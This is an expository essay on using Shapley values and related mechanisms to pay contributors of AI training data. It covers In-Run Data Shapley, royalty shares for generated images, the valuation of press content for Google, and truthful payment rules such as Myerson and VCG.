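
The first of the newer methods avoids retraining altogether. A company trains a neural network in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, works out for each one the gradient, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to change its error on that example, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang and colleagues, values the data at every step and adds up the results, which the additivity axiom permits. In its simpler, first-order version, the value of example *z* at step *t* is

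$$\eta_t \; g_t(v) \cdot g_t(z)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the step, and $g_t(v)$ and $g_t(z)$ are the gradients, at that step, of a validation example *v* and of *z*. If the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* also reduces the error on the validation example, and the value is positive.

The first-order version values each example separately, so two copies of a text in one batch both receive full credit. A second-order version adds a term for the overlap between an example and the rest of its batch, so the copies share the credit. For a payment scheme, this sharing matters more than the extra precision.

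Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-small, a language model far smaller than today's commercial ones, trained on a large public text collection with the copyrighted material removed. Training took about four days on one graphics processor. The first-order calculation added almost nothing to that time, and the second-order one roughly doubled it. The first-order version approximated the change in the model's error at a single step to within 10%, and the second-order version to within 4%. These percentages do not measure how close the values are to those from full retraining, which measure something different.

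The values were informative. About 16% of the texts in one large subset had negative second-order values, and after removing them the model needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test error. But a text's value depended on the stage of training. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages had positive values during the first few steps, then negative ones, and finally values near zero. A single document's pay would therefore depend partly on when it came up in training. Most of this luck would average out over a catalogue of many thousands of documents spread through the run.

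The company must choose the validation examples before training starts, although it can approximate the values later if it has saved intermediate versions of the model. The fast calculation assumes plain gradient descent, so it is only approximate for Adam, a popular refinement of that method. Only someone with access to the training run can do the calculation, so outsiders would have to trust the company or obtain a proof that it computed the values honestly.

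### Adding up fine-tuned models

Companies often adapt a finished language model with *preference data*, which consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked as better. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) relies on a property of this training. In theory, training on each data source multiplies the odds that the model gives one answer rather than another, by a factor that doesn't depend on which sources came before. If source A doubles the odds and source C triples them, a model trained on both should have six times the original odds.

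The valuer then trains only one model per source and calculates what every coalition's model would prefer:

$$\log \pi_S \approx \log \pi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} (\log \pi_i - \log \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer, and $\pi_i$ is the probability after training on source *i* alone. The left side is correct up to a constant that cancels when the valuer compares two answers to the same prompt. For nine sources, this takes nine training runs instead of 511. The valuer still has to score 512 coalitions, but that takes much less computation than training.

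Real training never reaches the theoretical optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked the shortcut on nine sources and four small language models. They compared the calculated preferences with those of models actually trained on three, six or nine sources. The discrepancy was at most twice the difference between two runs that differed only in random seed. That is good accuracy for preferences between answers, but it does not directly give the error in a Shapley value, which could be large in relative terms for a source worth close to nothing.

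The comparison models had also trained on one source after another, not on a mixture, which matters for near-duplicates. If A and B held the same preferences, training on the mixture would have the same target as training on A alone, but training on A and then B pushes the model toward that target twice. The method also cannot produce the text that a coalition's model would write, so Tamine and colleagues had each coalition choose from a fixed list of answers. They then scored the choices with three separate reward models, which gave broadly similar results for the sources.

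### Grouping the documents behind an AI answer

Some AI systems search for documents and write an answer from them. The model is already trained, so the utility of a coalition of documents is the quality of the answer it writes from those documents alone. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses 48 questions about Amazon products, with eight customer reviews for each. For each of the 255 combinations of reviews, a language model wrote a summary and then scored it four times. This cost about $1.30 per question.

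Perplexity, an AI search company, was handling over 400 million questions a month, and the same calculation would cost $520 million for that many questions. A cheaper model would cut this to $8.3 million, about what Perplexity was earning per month in March 2025.

To save computation, Ye and Yoganarasimhan use a second model to measure how similar the documents are and group those with nearly the same content. They then calculate exact values for the groups and split each group's value equally among its documents. In the example, this would group A and B and require three models instead of seven. It would also move one point from C to A and B, as a data union between them would. More computing reduces sampling error, but it reduces this shift only if the valuer uses it to break up the groups.

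The finer the groups, the smaller the error and the higher the cost:

| Rule | Cost relative to exact values | Average error | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | almost 0 | 158% | 0.33 |
| Split by relevance to the question | almost 0 | 32% | 0.34 |
| Very coarse groups | 2% | 26% | 0.23 |
| Medium groups | 38% | 17% | 0.16 |
| Fine groups | 60% | 12% | 0.09 |

The percentages exaggerate the equal split's error because they give heavy weight to reviews that are worth almost nothing, which an equal split overpays. When error is measured in points, with the average review worth 1.08, very coarse groups remove only about 30% of the equal split's error. Halving that error takes more than a third of the computation needed for exact values.

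Even the exact values are uncertain, because a language model writes a different summary each time and does not always give the same summary the same score. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute 53% of the variance to the writing and 47% to the scoring. They averaged the scores but used only one summary per combination of documents, so repeating the exact calculation would yield somewhat different payments. They tested the method on real sets of up to ten reviews, but their tests on sets of 30 documents used only artificial values.

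### When measuring costs more than the share

In *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, a report to the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright (CSPLA), Farchy and Blain (2025) propose an economic test. If working out the shares costs as much as the use of the works brings in, there is nothing left to share. By this test, fine groups would have been unaffordable for Perplexity, costing about $5 million a month, or 60% of its revenue, even with the cheaper model.

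Farchy and Blain conclude that current methods fail the test for general-purpose models, where one catalogue rarely makes a decisive difference. They add that the data still has value, but measuring it this way is too expensive. The methods can pass the test for specialised models that draw on a limited number of known catalogues. Measured contributions would then help mainly with the last step of calculating payments, dividing an agreed sum among the rightholders.

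Methods that need little enough computation to be practical can still be too inaccurate. Farchy and Blain cite an experiment on a modest collection of music that estimated each track's influence with little or no retraining. The estimates had a correlation of only about 30% with the results of retraining on subsets of the music. Such estimates may point towards the more influential tracks on average, but they leave most of the differences between tracks unexplained, and a payment scheme has to pay according to those differences. Farchy and Blain also thought In-Run Data Shapley was promising but unproven at large scale, and unable to value data for each separate output.

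A valuer can cut the cost by calculating exact values for only a random sample of questions, an option that Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest for sharing subscription revenue. A sample of 100,000 questions would cost $130,000 at their prices. A publisher whose documents appear in one answer in a hundred would appear about 1,000 times in the sample, which leaves a sampling error of around 3%. A website that appears in one answer in 100,000 would appear once on average, and more than a third of samples would miss it entirely. Its payments would be right on average over many years but would vary widely from month to month.

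### People, catalogues and publishers

When a model is trained on data from thousands of people, nobody can yet estimate the value of each person's data reliably enough to base payments on it. The values are too small compared with the noise, and calculating them would usually cost more than the payments themselves. Farchy and Blain report that the image library Shutterstock paid contributors an average of $0.0078 per image every six months, and $46 per portfolio. A calculation costing one cent per image would cost more than the payment, while one costing a dollar per portfolio would take about 2% of it.

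Catalogues are a more promising unit, and Farchy and Blain recommend them for negotiations. A valuer can assess nine sources of preference data with nine training runs, or a few dozen hospitals by sampling, if the model is specialised and the sources differ enough to affect it visibly. It would be sensible to repeat the calculation with new random seeds and pay two catalogues differently only if the gap between their values is clearly larger than the variation between repetitions. Publishers that appear often in AI answers can be paid based on a sample of questions. Smaller ones would need to pool their documents or accept payments averaged over a long period.

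Someone still has to divide a catalogue's payment among the people behind it, either equally or by number of works, and neither method measures each person's contribution. The choice of groups also changes the amounts, so contributors have reason to settle the groups before anyone calculates a value, preferably using existing bodies such as hospitals, publishers and collecting societies.

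## Turning shares into sums of money

Even with an agreed utility and precise estimates, the values for A, B and C are in points of accuracy (10, 10 and 16), not money. By the efficiency axiom, they add up to the model's gain of 36 points, but no axiom sets a price per point. The formula in Ghorbani and Zou begins with an arbitrary constant, and in a payment scheme that constant would be the price per point.

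The difficulty would disappear if utility were measured in money. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), efficiency means that the players share all the revenue of the full coalition. But measuring utility in money requires estimating revenue from products the company never sold, so most designs set the total payment outside the formula. In *Dealer* (Liu, 2020), a marketplace broker has a budget for each model, sets base pay by relative Shapley value, and pays extra to people who accept more privacy risk than they wanted. *Compensation Design* (2026) also starts from a fixed budget.

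### From revenue to payment

Farchy and Blain split the calculation into three steps. The first is to identify the *base*, the revenue that contributors should share in. The second is to set the percentage of the base that goes to them, and the third is to divide that amount among them. The Shapley value is normally used only in the third step.

Suppose the company earns $1,000,000 from the model and owes its contributors 18% of that. The payment pool is $180,000, so each of the 36 points is worth $5,000. The three scoring rules from the earlier comparison, all of which fit the same final model, now give three sets of payments:

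| How the company scores a coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy gained | $50,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| The same, but a single contributor's data count as an untrained model | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| 36 if the gain is at least 30 points, otherwise 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

Moving from the first rule to the third costs A as much as cutting the contributors' percentage from 18% to 10.8% would, and benefits C as much as raising it to 27% would. Contributors who bargain hard over the percentage but leave the utility to the company's engineers may be focusing on the less important term.

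The arithmetic can also go wrong. Farchy and Blain illustrate the third step with three copyright owners whose data helped a model to generate an image that earned $100. They give the owners $42.50, $32.50 and $25, but two of the marginal contributions are wrong by 10 points each. The correct Shapley values are 45, 30 and 25. On a pool of $180,000, the same error would move $4,500 from the first owner to the second. The owners could find the error only because the report prints the utility of every coalition.

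Copyright practice calculates the base from revenue strongly linked to the works, so a cinema's sales of sweets do not count. A company that chooses to give a service away cannot claim that the base is zero. For AI, Farchy and Blain want the base to be revenue from deployment, when customers use a system, because developing a model earns nothing by itself. They would also include firms that build applications on someone else's model, which can count the same money twice. If an application earns $1,000,000 and its maker pays $300,000 of that to the model's developer, adding the two revenues gives $1,300,000, although customers paid only $1,000,000. Farchy and Blain ask the French economics ministry to help map who earns what before anyone sets a rate.

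### Paying by what a system is for

Farchy and Blain found no general economic rule behind the percentages in the cultural industries. French authors receive on average 10% of bookshop revenue, while Spotify keeps about 30% of its revenue and passes on the rest. Both figures come from custom and negotiation. For AI they propose three levels of pay, which depend on the *intended purpose* of the finished system:

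| Level of pay | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Uses a great mass of data in which protected works are replaceable | A model that learned partly from literary texts answers an insurer's customers |
| Intermediate | Needs particular works, but does not produce rivals to them | A tool identifies a piece of music as it plays |
| High | Needs particular works and produces rivals to them | A model generates illustrations that can replace an illustrator's |

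Music licensing already applies this principle. SACEM, the French collecting society for composers and music publishers, charges hairdressers who play background music a much lower percentage of revenue than discotheques.

The intermediate and high levels differ only in the harm to the contributors' market. The system depends on the works at both levels, so a Shapley calculation could give the contributors identical values. A utility that measures model quality doesn't include market harm.

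Farchy and Blain reject charging by how the developer uses the data, with a low price for general training and a high one for the later specialised training that adapts a model to a task. A developer could buy data at the low price and use them for specialised training, and outsiders would rarely find out. Their scheme instead bases pay on what the finished system does, which anyone can see. But general-purpose systems fit the scheme badly. The same chatbot can answer an insurer's customers and write a short story in a living author's style. It would seem to call for basic pay because of its breadth and high pay because of its stories, so someone would have to separate the revenue from the two uses. The scheme also doesn't set a percentage for any level. Rightholders would propose the rates and renegotiate them each year.

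### What Google would owe the Swiss press

Johann, Drazilova and colleagues (2023), in *The value of journalistic content for the Google search engine in Switzerland*, carried out the first two steps in full. They work for the consulting firm FehrAdvice, and the Swiss media publishers' association commissioned the study. As Farchy and Blain retell it, the calculation has four stages:

1. The market brings in about CHF 1 billion a year, mostly from advertising.
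2. About 55% of searches concern information of the kind that the press supplies, which leaves CHF 550 million.
3. About 70% of users would not have used the search engine without press content, which leaves CHF 385 million.
4. The press should receive 40% of that, or CHF 154 million.

Farchy and Blain give 345 million for the third stage, but the correct figure is 385 million (70% of 550 million), as in FehrAdvice's *Study on ancillary copyright and related rights* (2023). Their final sum is correct and equals 15.4% of the starting revenue.

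The first three stages estimate how much of the revenue depends on the press. Each multiplies the result, so an error in any one changes the result in the same proportion. Project DISCO's *The Value of All the News Research That’s (Not) Fit to Print* objects that the 55% counts all "information searches", which need not be searches for news. If the true figure were 5%, the press would receive CHF 14 million.

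The 70% is doubtful as well. Farchy and Blain describe it as the share of people who would have gone elsewhere. FehrAdvice's *Removing Journalism from Google Is Not Neutral* (2025), a later calculation for eight EU countries, describes it as the share of users who prefer journalistic sources when they search for information. Many people would miss the news in their search results but keep using Google. The European calculation starts from €6.22 billion of search revenue and arrives at between €766 million and €1.17 billion a year for publishers.

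*Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Paul Liu, 2025) reports that Google removed European news from the search results of 1% of users in eight EU countries. Their use of Google fell by 0.8%, and Google's revenue from search advertising did not change measurably. This is a leave-one-out test that treats the whole press as a single contributor, and the press's measured contribution to that revenue was about zero. Even if revenue had also fallen by 0.8%, the loss would have been around €50 million based on FehrAdvice's revenue figure, a fifteenth of FehrAdvice's lower estimate.

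FehrAdvice replies that removing journalism erodes trust, which makes advertising less effective, and that journalism matters most at times such as elections. An experiment on a small group of users could miss a slow loss of reputation, but it is still better evidence of what people do than their stated preferences. Each side paid for the research that supports its position.

The 40% share matters less than whether the press really adds CHF 385 million to what Google earns without it. If it does, and the press could earn none of that money alone, the Shapley value for a game between the two gives the press half, or CHF 192.5 million. This is more than the figure in the publishers' own study. If the press adds nothing, its Shapley value is zero. A formula for sharing the money cannot settle how much the press adds.

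### A royalty for each image

Where customers pay for each image or text, the division can start from the individual sale. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, call their version the Shapley Royalty Share. (Wang also led the work on In-Run Data Shapley.) A generated picture has no correct answer, so accuracy cannot serve as the utility. They ask instead how likely a model trained on a coalition's data would have been to produce the same picture *x*:

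$$v(S) = \log_2 \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}$$

Here $p_S(x)$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the coalition's model gives to the picture, and $p_\emptyset(x)$ is the probability given by a baseline model trained without any of the owners' data. The coalition's value is measured in bits. For example, a coalition is worth 3 bits if its model is eight times as likely as the baseline to produce the picture.

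Suppose there are two data owners. The first owner's data make the picture four times as likely (2 bits), the second's make it twice as likely (1 bit), and both together make it sixteen times as likely (4 bits). The first owner adds 2 bits when joining first and 3 when joining second, so their Shapley value is the average, 2.5 bits. The second owner's is 1.5. Wang and colleagues then divide each value by the total, which gives 62.5% and 37.5%. If the customer pays a dollar and the developer keeps nothing, the owners receive 62.5 and 37.5 cents.

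They tested this on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, treating each painter as one copyright owner. They fine-tuned an image model on different combinations of the four, then calculated each painter's share for original and generated paintings. The largest share went to the painter whose style the picture resembled, and when a prompt asked for a blend of styles, each of those painters received credit. A test with four brands' logos gave similar results.

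The test was easy because four famous painters are about as distinct as data sources can be. It was also flawed because the image model had already learned from a huge web collection that very probably contained reproductions of their work. The shares therefore measure only what the extra training added and miss anything the model had already learned from the same painters.

In a text experiment, Wang and colleagues used a small language model and data from five owners: two collections of medical papers, Wikipedia, the code site GitHub, and EuroParl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts scored highest and the other medical collection also scored well. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and EuroParl had a negative one. For a Swedish speech from the Parliament, EuroParl scored far above the rest.

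Running the calculation for every sale would take too much computation, so one proposal is to average the shares over a sample of sales and apply the average to the day's revenue. This works only if prices are unrelated to shares. Suppose half of the pictures sell for $1 and depend entirely on A's data, while the other half sell for $3 and depend entirely on C's. The average share is 50% each, but C's pictures bring in three quarters of the money.

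### Pictures that owe nothing to the owners

Wang and colleagues also had the logo model produce logos for Coca-Cola and DHL. The four owners in the experiment were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and none of their data contained either logo. The four owners' shares were nearly equal. They welcome this result because no owner gets a disproportionate amount.

This result is poor for payment because dividing by the total discards the total's size, so four tiny values can produce the same shares as four large ones. If a customer paid a dollar for the imitation Coca-Cola logo, each of the four brands would receive about 25 cents for a picture to which it had contributed almost nothing, which goes against the spirit of the null-player axiom. Coca-Cola would receive nothing because it was not among the owners.

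Dividing a customer's total payment by total bits gives different results from dividing the price of each picture separately. Suppose a customer buys two pictures at a dollar each. The first draws 8 bits from the owner of the Van Gogh paintings and none from the other three owners, and the second draws a hundredth of a bit from each of the four. Dividing picture by picture gives the Van Gogh owner $1.25 and the others 25 cents each. Dividing the total gives the Van Gogh owner $1.99 and the others a quarter of a cent each. The bits are additive across pictures, but the dollar amounts are not, because the number of bits per dollar varies from picture to picture.

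Pooling prevents payments for nothing, but it also gives the price of the second picture to someone who barely contributed to it. A better rule would pay no royalty on a picture whose total value is no larger than the difference between two training runs. The company could keep that money or put it into a common fund.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem and concede that efficiency "loses meaning when considering ratios". They use bits only because nobody knows the revenue that each coalition would have earned. Any set of positive scores can be scaled to add up to the pool. In the example, the scaled Banzhaf values pay $50,400, $50,400 and $79,200. Wang and colleagues suggest that a semivalue without the efficiency axiom might suit royalties just as well. Losing efficiency removes the main reason for preferring Shapley to the alternatives, so its supporters would need to argue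 for it on other grounds.

### Should a harmful contributor pay?

Applied strictly, the formula would charge EuroParl for every medical text, because its values there are negative. Wang and colleagues set negative values to zero before they calculate the shares. This seems humane, but it reduces the shares of the contributors with positive values.

Suppose D joins A, B and C with data that lower accuracy by 4 points whichever coalition D enters. The Shapley values are 10, 10, 16 and −4, the total gain falls to 32 points, and at $5,000 a point the pool falls to $160,000. Under the strict rule, D pays $20,000 and the others receive $50,000, $50,000 and $80,000 as before. If D's value is set to zero instead, the $160,000 is divided in proportion to the positive values, which add up to 36. A and B then receive $44,444 each and C receives $71,111, so together they bear the whole $20,000 loss from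 D's data.

Setting negative values to zero preserves symmetry but not efficiency, since the values no longer add up to the gain. Additivity fails too. A contributor worth 2 points on one product and −2 on another is paid for 2 points if the company keeps the accounts separate, but nothing if it combines them. The rule also encourages owners to split a mixed collection in two, so that the useful part earns money and the harmful part doesn't reduce their payment.

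Sampling error makes matters worse. Some estimates for a contributor whose true value is zero will be positive and others negative, and the rule pays for the positive ones without charging for the negative ones. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of one point, that contributor receives about 0.4 points on average, or about $2,000 in the example. With thousands of low-value contributors, these payments could use up much of the pool.

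*Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) compares three ways to treat negative marginal contributions before averaging: keep them, set them to zero, or drop the minus sign. For a contributor who adds 2 points in one joining order and subtracts 4 in the other, the three methods give averages of −1, 1 and 3. Dropping the minus sign identified influential data best in a test on a small set of flower measurements. Using it to set pay would be perverse, because a contributor could earn more by doing more damage.

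A better solution is to change the utility rather than the values. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* notes that payoffs cannot be negative if adding members never lowers a coalition's utility and the rule never pays a negative amount to someone who never does harm. The Shapley value meets the second condition. The company can meet the first by scoring each coalition on the best model obtainable from any part of its data. D's data then never change a coalition's score, so D is a null player with a value of zero, and A, B and C keep their original payments. All four axioms hold. The company must leave D's data out of the product, and it should check this choice on fresh examples, because the best of many models can score well by luck.

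Under such a rule, the Nottingham health centre, which had a negative value for predicting colon cancer, would receive nothing or a small positive amount. Charging it would be hard to defend, because it supplied real records and could not have known they would harm this model. Ghorbani and Zou attribute the negative value to its patients' unusual ages, but their evidence is weak. Their 3,180 patients were spread across 22 centres, an average of about 145 each, and a test on so few people can easily miss an age difference that is clear in the full group. The negative value could partly be due to chance.

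Paying nothing is also harsh if the company asked for the records. A flat fee for accurate data, separate from the pool, would pay for the centre's work without rewarding it for a contribution it didn't make. Whether such fees attract good data depends on contributors' costs.

### The company as a player

All of these payments depend on the 18%, which the example assumed. One way to calculate it is the composite game, in which data are worth nothing until the developer joins. Wang and colleagues tried this on a Van Gogh imitation and a Sprite logo, and the developer's share was far larger than any owner's.

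In the example, if revenue rises in proportion to accuracy, the developer's 20.5 of the 36 points are worth $569,000 of the $1,000,000, and the contributors share the remaining $431,000. That is much more than they would get with 18%.

The developer's share equals the average performance of models trained on random groups of contributors of every size, from none to all of them. If a model performs almost as well with a tenth of its contributors as with all of them, the developer gets about nine tenths or more. Large models trained on many similar sources would tend towards this result, so the people whose data are easiest to replace have the least to gain from the calculation.

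The list of players matters just as much. A supplier of computing power could argue that there would be no model without its chips either. If it joins the game as a second indispensable player, the contributors' share falls from 43% to 26%, and if an equally indispensable electricity company joins as well, it falls to 18%, although nobody's work has changed. One could object that chips and power have market prices, so the company should deduct them as costs before it shares anything. That seems right for suppliers that are easy to replace, but a company could then say the same of A and B.

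Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, propose Asymmetric Data Shapley, another way to handle different kinds of contributions. It covers original data, data derived from them, and services such as checking labels. The valuer groups these in the documented order of production. Each group receives exactly the value it adds to the groups before it, and its members divide that amount by the ordinary Shapley rule.

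Suppose data raise accuracy by 30 points and a label check adds 6 more. If the check is worth nothing alone, ordinary Shapley values credit 33 points to the data and 3 to the check. Asymmetric Data Shapley credits 30 to the data and 6 to the check, and it doesn't require a value for a label check without data.

Asymmetric Data Shapley also treats copies differently. In a test with images of handwritten digits, Zheng and colleagues valued two original data sets, a service that removed duplicates, and an exact copy of the cleaned data. Ordinary Shapley values gave the copy about 0.14 of the 0.38 gain in accuracy and the cleaning service almost nothing. Asymmetric Data Shapley gave the copy zero.

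In the running example, the payments depend on how B got its data. If records show that B copied A's data, then A and C form the first group and B forms the second. The values for A, B and C become 21, 0 and 15, and the payments become $105,000, $0 and $75,000. If B collected similar data independently, all three are in one group and the payments stay at $50,000, $50,000 and $80,000. Fair payment therefore requires reliable provenance, the record of where data came from.

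The developer's share, however, depends entirely on the order. If the data come first, they produce nothing without a developer, so the developer receives all 36 points, whereas if the developer comes first, the contributors receive them all. Zheng and colleagues instead use the method to value data and data services, and they describe the firm that organises production as a broker. When the documents leave the order uncertain, they report a range of possible values, which here would run from zero to all 36 points.

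*AME* (2026) goes further and uses a single Shapley calculation for generated images to cover different types of contributors, at stages such as training and generation, then allocates revenue. It defines a coalition's utility as how similar the images it can generate are to the target image, with a penalty for small coalitions. This common scale makes the contributions comparable, but similarity to a picture may not be a fair measure of what an engineer or a chip supplier did.

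The company's share therefore has to be negotiated. Farchy and Blain expect the outcome to depend on the bargaining power of the two sides, and they ask whether a dominant company can negotiate on fair terms, which they treat as a question of competition law. A contributor who thinks 18% is too little may have a better chance of raising it by going to a competition authority than by finding a better way to calculate Shapley values.

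## Whether the payments bring in good data

The payments of $50,000, $50,000 and $80,000 divide a gain that the company has already made. A contributor who has not yet shared anything has to decide whether the payment would make up for the burdens of sharing. Collecting and cleaning data takes work, contracts need lawyers, and the people in the records lose some privacy. The utility function leaves out all of these burdens.

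### When a fair share is below cost

Suppose that sharing costs C $90,000. C's Shapley payment is only $80,000, so C doesn't share, and the model's gain halves from 36 points to 18. If revenue is proportional to the gain, it falls from $1,000,000 to $500,000. The pool shrinks to $90,000, and A and B get $45,000 each. The company's 82% share of the revenue falls by $410,000. Paying C another $10,000 would have prevented this.

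The *participation condition* requires that each contributor receive at least what sharing the data costs them. None of the four axioms implies it.

One departure can also cause another. If A leaves, the model loses nothing because B's data repeat A's. But B's Shapley value then rises to 21 points and C's falls to 15, which cuts C's payment from $80,000 to $75,000. If C's cost were $78,000, C would then leave too, and the company would lose data it needs.

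Shapley payments can also be too high. Suppose that sharing data costs A $20,000 and B $30,000, and the company needs data from only one of them. Under the Shapley payments both take part, and B spends $30,000 preparing data that don't improve the model.

Only the contributors know their own costs. If the company asks for those costs, buys only the data worth having, and tops up any share that falls short of the reported cost, C has a reason to report $150,000. The company needs a *truthful payment rule*, under which contributors do best by reporting their real costs.

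### Why value-based pay rewards misreporting

*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that paying people their leave-one-out or Shapley value does not meet this requirement. In the paper's model, a platform decides how much data each buyer gets from each seller. Buyers gain from a lower error on their validation sets. Seller *j* bears a cost $c_j f_j$, where $f_j$ measures how much *j* shares and $c_j$ is a cost factor that only *j* knows. Each seller reports a factor $\hat c_j$, which may be false, and the platform chooses the amounts that maximise the buyers' gains minus the reported costs. A seller who reports a higher cost therefore sells the same amount or less.

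Suppose the platform pays each seller their leave-one-out value. When seller *j* raises the reported cost slightly, *j*'s profit $u_j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial \hat c_j} = (\hat c_j - c_j)\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \hat c_j} + \sum_{k \neq j} \hat c_k\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \hat c_j}$$

The first term is zero when *j* reports honestly, because selling slightly less data lowers *j*'s cost by as much as it lowers the payment. The second term comes from the other sellers and is zero only by coincidence. If the platform replaces some of *j*'s data with theirs, the model stays good, which supports *j*'s payment, while the other sellers bear the cost of the replacement. *j* therefore gains by overstating its cost. If the platform instead buys less from the others when it buys less from *j*, the second term is negative and *j* gains by understating its cost.

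Fan and colleagues make the same point about Shapley payments, which also depend on what the platform buys. They simulated one buyer who wants to estimate an average and three sellers with noisy estimates of their own. A seller whose true cost factor was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The Shapley misreport raised the total of the buyer's error and the sellers' costs by 8%. They give 2% for the leave-one-out misreport, but their formula for it uses a report of 6 instead of 9.

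The problem arises only when reported costs affect what the company buys. If the company takes all the data and divides a fixed pool, as in the example, nobody reports a cost, so nobody can misreport one, but the company cannot tell who will leave.

### Two truthful payment rules

Economists solved the general problem decades ago, and Fan and colleagues adapt two of the solutions to data. The Myerson payment, named after the economist Roger Myerson, is

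$$P_j = \hat c_j f_j(\hat c_j) + \int_{\hat c_j}^{\infty} f_j(u)\,du$$

Here $f_j(u)$ is the amount the platform would buy from *j* at a reported cost of *u*. The seller receives the reported cost plus a bonus equal to the total of the amounts the platform would still have bought at every higher cost.

The bonus makes honesty the best choice. If you plot the amount of data the platform buys against the seller's reported cost, an honest seller's profit is the area under the curve to the right of their true cost. A seller who overstates the cost loses the part of that area between the true and reported costs, and gains a rectangle of the same width whose height is the smaller amount the platform now buys. The curve never rises, so the rectangle is never larger than the area lost. A seller who understates the cost sells extra data for less than it costs them to share.

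The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, or VCG, pays sellers for the difference their presence makes to everyone else:

$$P_j = \Bigl[\sum_i v_i - \sum_{k \neq j} \hat c_k f_k\Bigr]_{\text{with } j} - \Bigl[\sum_i v_i - \sum_{k \neq j} \hat c_k f_k\Bigr]_{\text{without } j}$$

Here $v_i$ is buyer *i*'s gain. Each bracket is the buyers' gains minus the other sellers' costs, once with *j* in the market and once after the platform has chosen again without *j*. Leave-one-out omits the other sellers' costs from both brackets, so it rewards *j* for shifting costs onto them.

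Assume that the company must buy all of a contributor's data or none of it, and that 36 points bring in $1,000,000. The best choice is to buy from A and C. Under both rules, C receives $500,000 and A receives $30,000. C's data raise revenue by $500,000, so the company would buy them at any reported cost up to that amount. The company would prefer A to B as long as A reported a cost below $30,000.

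| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing | $20,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $140,000 |
| Shapley share of the pool | $50,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| Truthful payment | $30,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $530,000 |

C cannot raise this payment by reporting $400,000, and would lose it by reporting $600,000.

Fan and colleagues prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest payment that is truthful and meets the participation condition. Truthfulness fixes how the payment changes with the reported cost, leaving only a constant to choose. The participation condition rules out a negative constant, and the Myerson payment sets it to zero. They also prove that the VCG payment equals the Myerson payment when the platform can choose any amounts.

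"Smallest" means smallest for a given purchasing policy. The company could instead offer C a fixed $100,000 or nothing. This is also truthful, since the price doesn't depend on what C says its cost is, and it saves $400,000 if C accepts. But if C's cost turns out to be $120,000, C will refuse and the company will lose $500,000 of revenue. A company with a rough idea of contributors' costs may reasonably prefer a fixed offer.

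### What truthful payments give up

Truthful payments violate the symmetry axiom. A and B hold equally valuable data, but A gets $30,000, while B gets nothing and spends nothing. A's payment depends on B's cost, not on A's contribution.

In *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026) start from a similar case, where a market that maximises revenue picks one of several equally good data sets and leaves the other sellers unpaid. They propose maximising revenue while guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment. They prove that finding the best solution is computationally intractable in general, even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for everyone. Their fast approximate method guarantees only a fraction of the best revenue and of each minimum, and the fraction shrinks as the number of sellers grows. A minimum set at a contributor's cost is of little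 use if the market may pay only part of it. The method's guarantee also requires diminishing returns, which the example lacks, since A's data add 18 points alone and 24 after C's. Joseph and colleagues leave open how to get sellers to report their minimums truthfully.

Truthful payments can also cost more than the data bring in. Without B, A's payment would rise from $30,000 to $666,667, because the company would have only C's 12 points if A left too. C would still receive $500,000, bringing the total to $1,166,667, more than the whole revenue. Fan and colleagues show that if the data have diminishing returns, several buyers can split the payments and all still gain, but they have no solution for data that are worth more together than apart.

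The problem is harder if the buyer's gain is also private. C's data are worth $500,000 to the company and cost C $90,000. To stop C from overstating the cost, the rule must pay C what the data are worth to the company. To stop the company from understating their worth, it must charge the company only C's cost, so someone else would have to supply the missing $410,000. Fan and colleagues prove that no rule can always keep both sides truthful, leave neither worse off, choose the best purchases and avoid a deficit. Any rule that meets all these conditions except choosing the best purchases can lose almost all of the possible gain.

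This is the realistic case when a company computes the values itself, since it can choose a utility that makes the data look less useful. *The Price is Right* presents a truthful rule that makes the best purchases, meets the participation condition and balances the budget at the lowest possible price. It treats only the sellers' costs as private, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result. But when data complement each other, such a rule may have to charge the buyer more than the data are worth, as in the example without B.

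### Whether underpaid contributors leave

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, argue that companies can't rely on underpaid contributors to keep supplying data in the long run. In the market they describe, sellers write or label training examples. Everyone sees how much each data set would improve each buyer's model. Sellers set their prices, and buyers then choose the best bundle they can afford.

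A buyer will pay at most what a data set adds to the rest of its purchases, or what remains of its budget if that is less. The seller sets the price at whichever buyer's limit brings in the most money. If one buyer would pay up to $100 and another up to $60, the seller charges $60 and sells to both. Zhang and colleagues call this the *fairshare* price. With one buyer and one seller, it equals the buyer's whole gain or whole budget, whichever is smaller. In the example with A and B, B would get nothing if the company had already bought A's data, as under leave-one-out.

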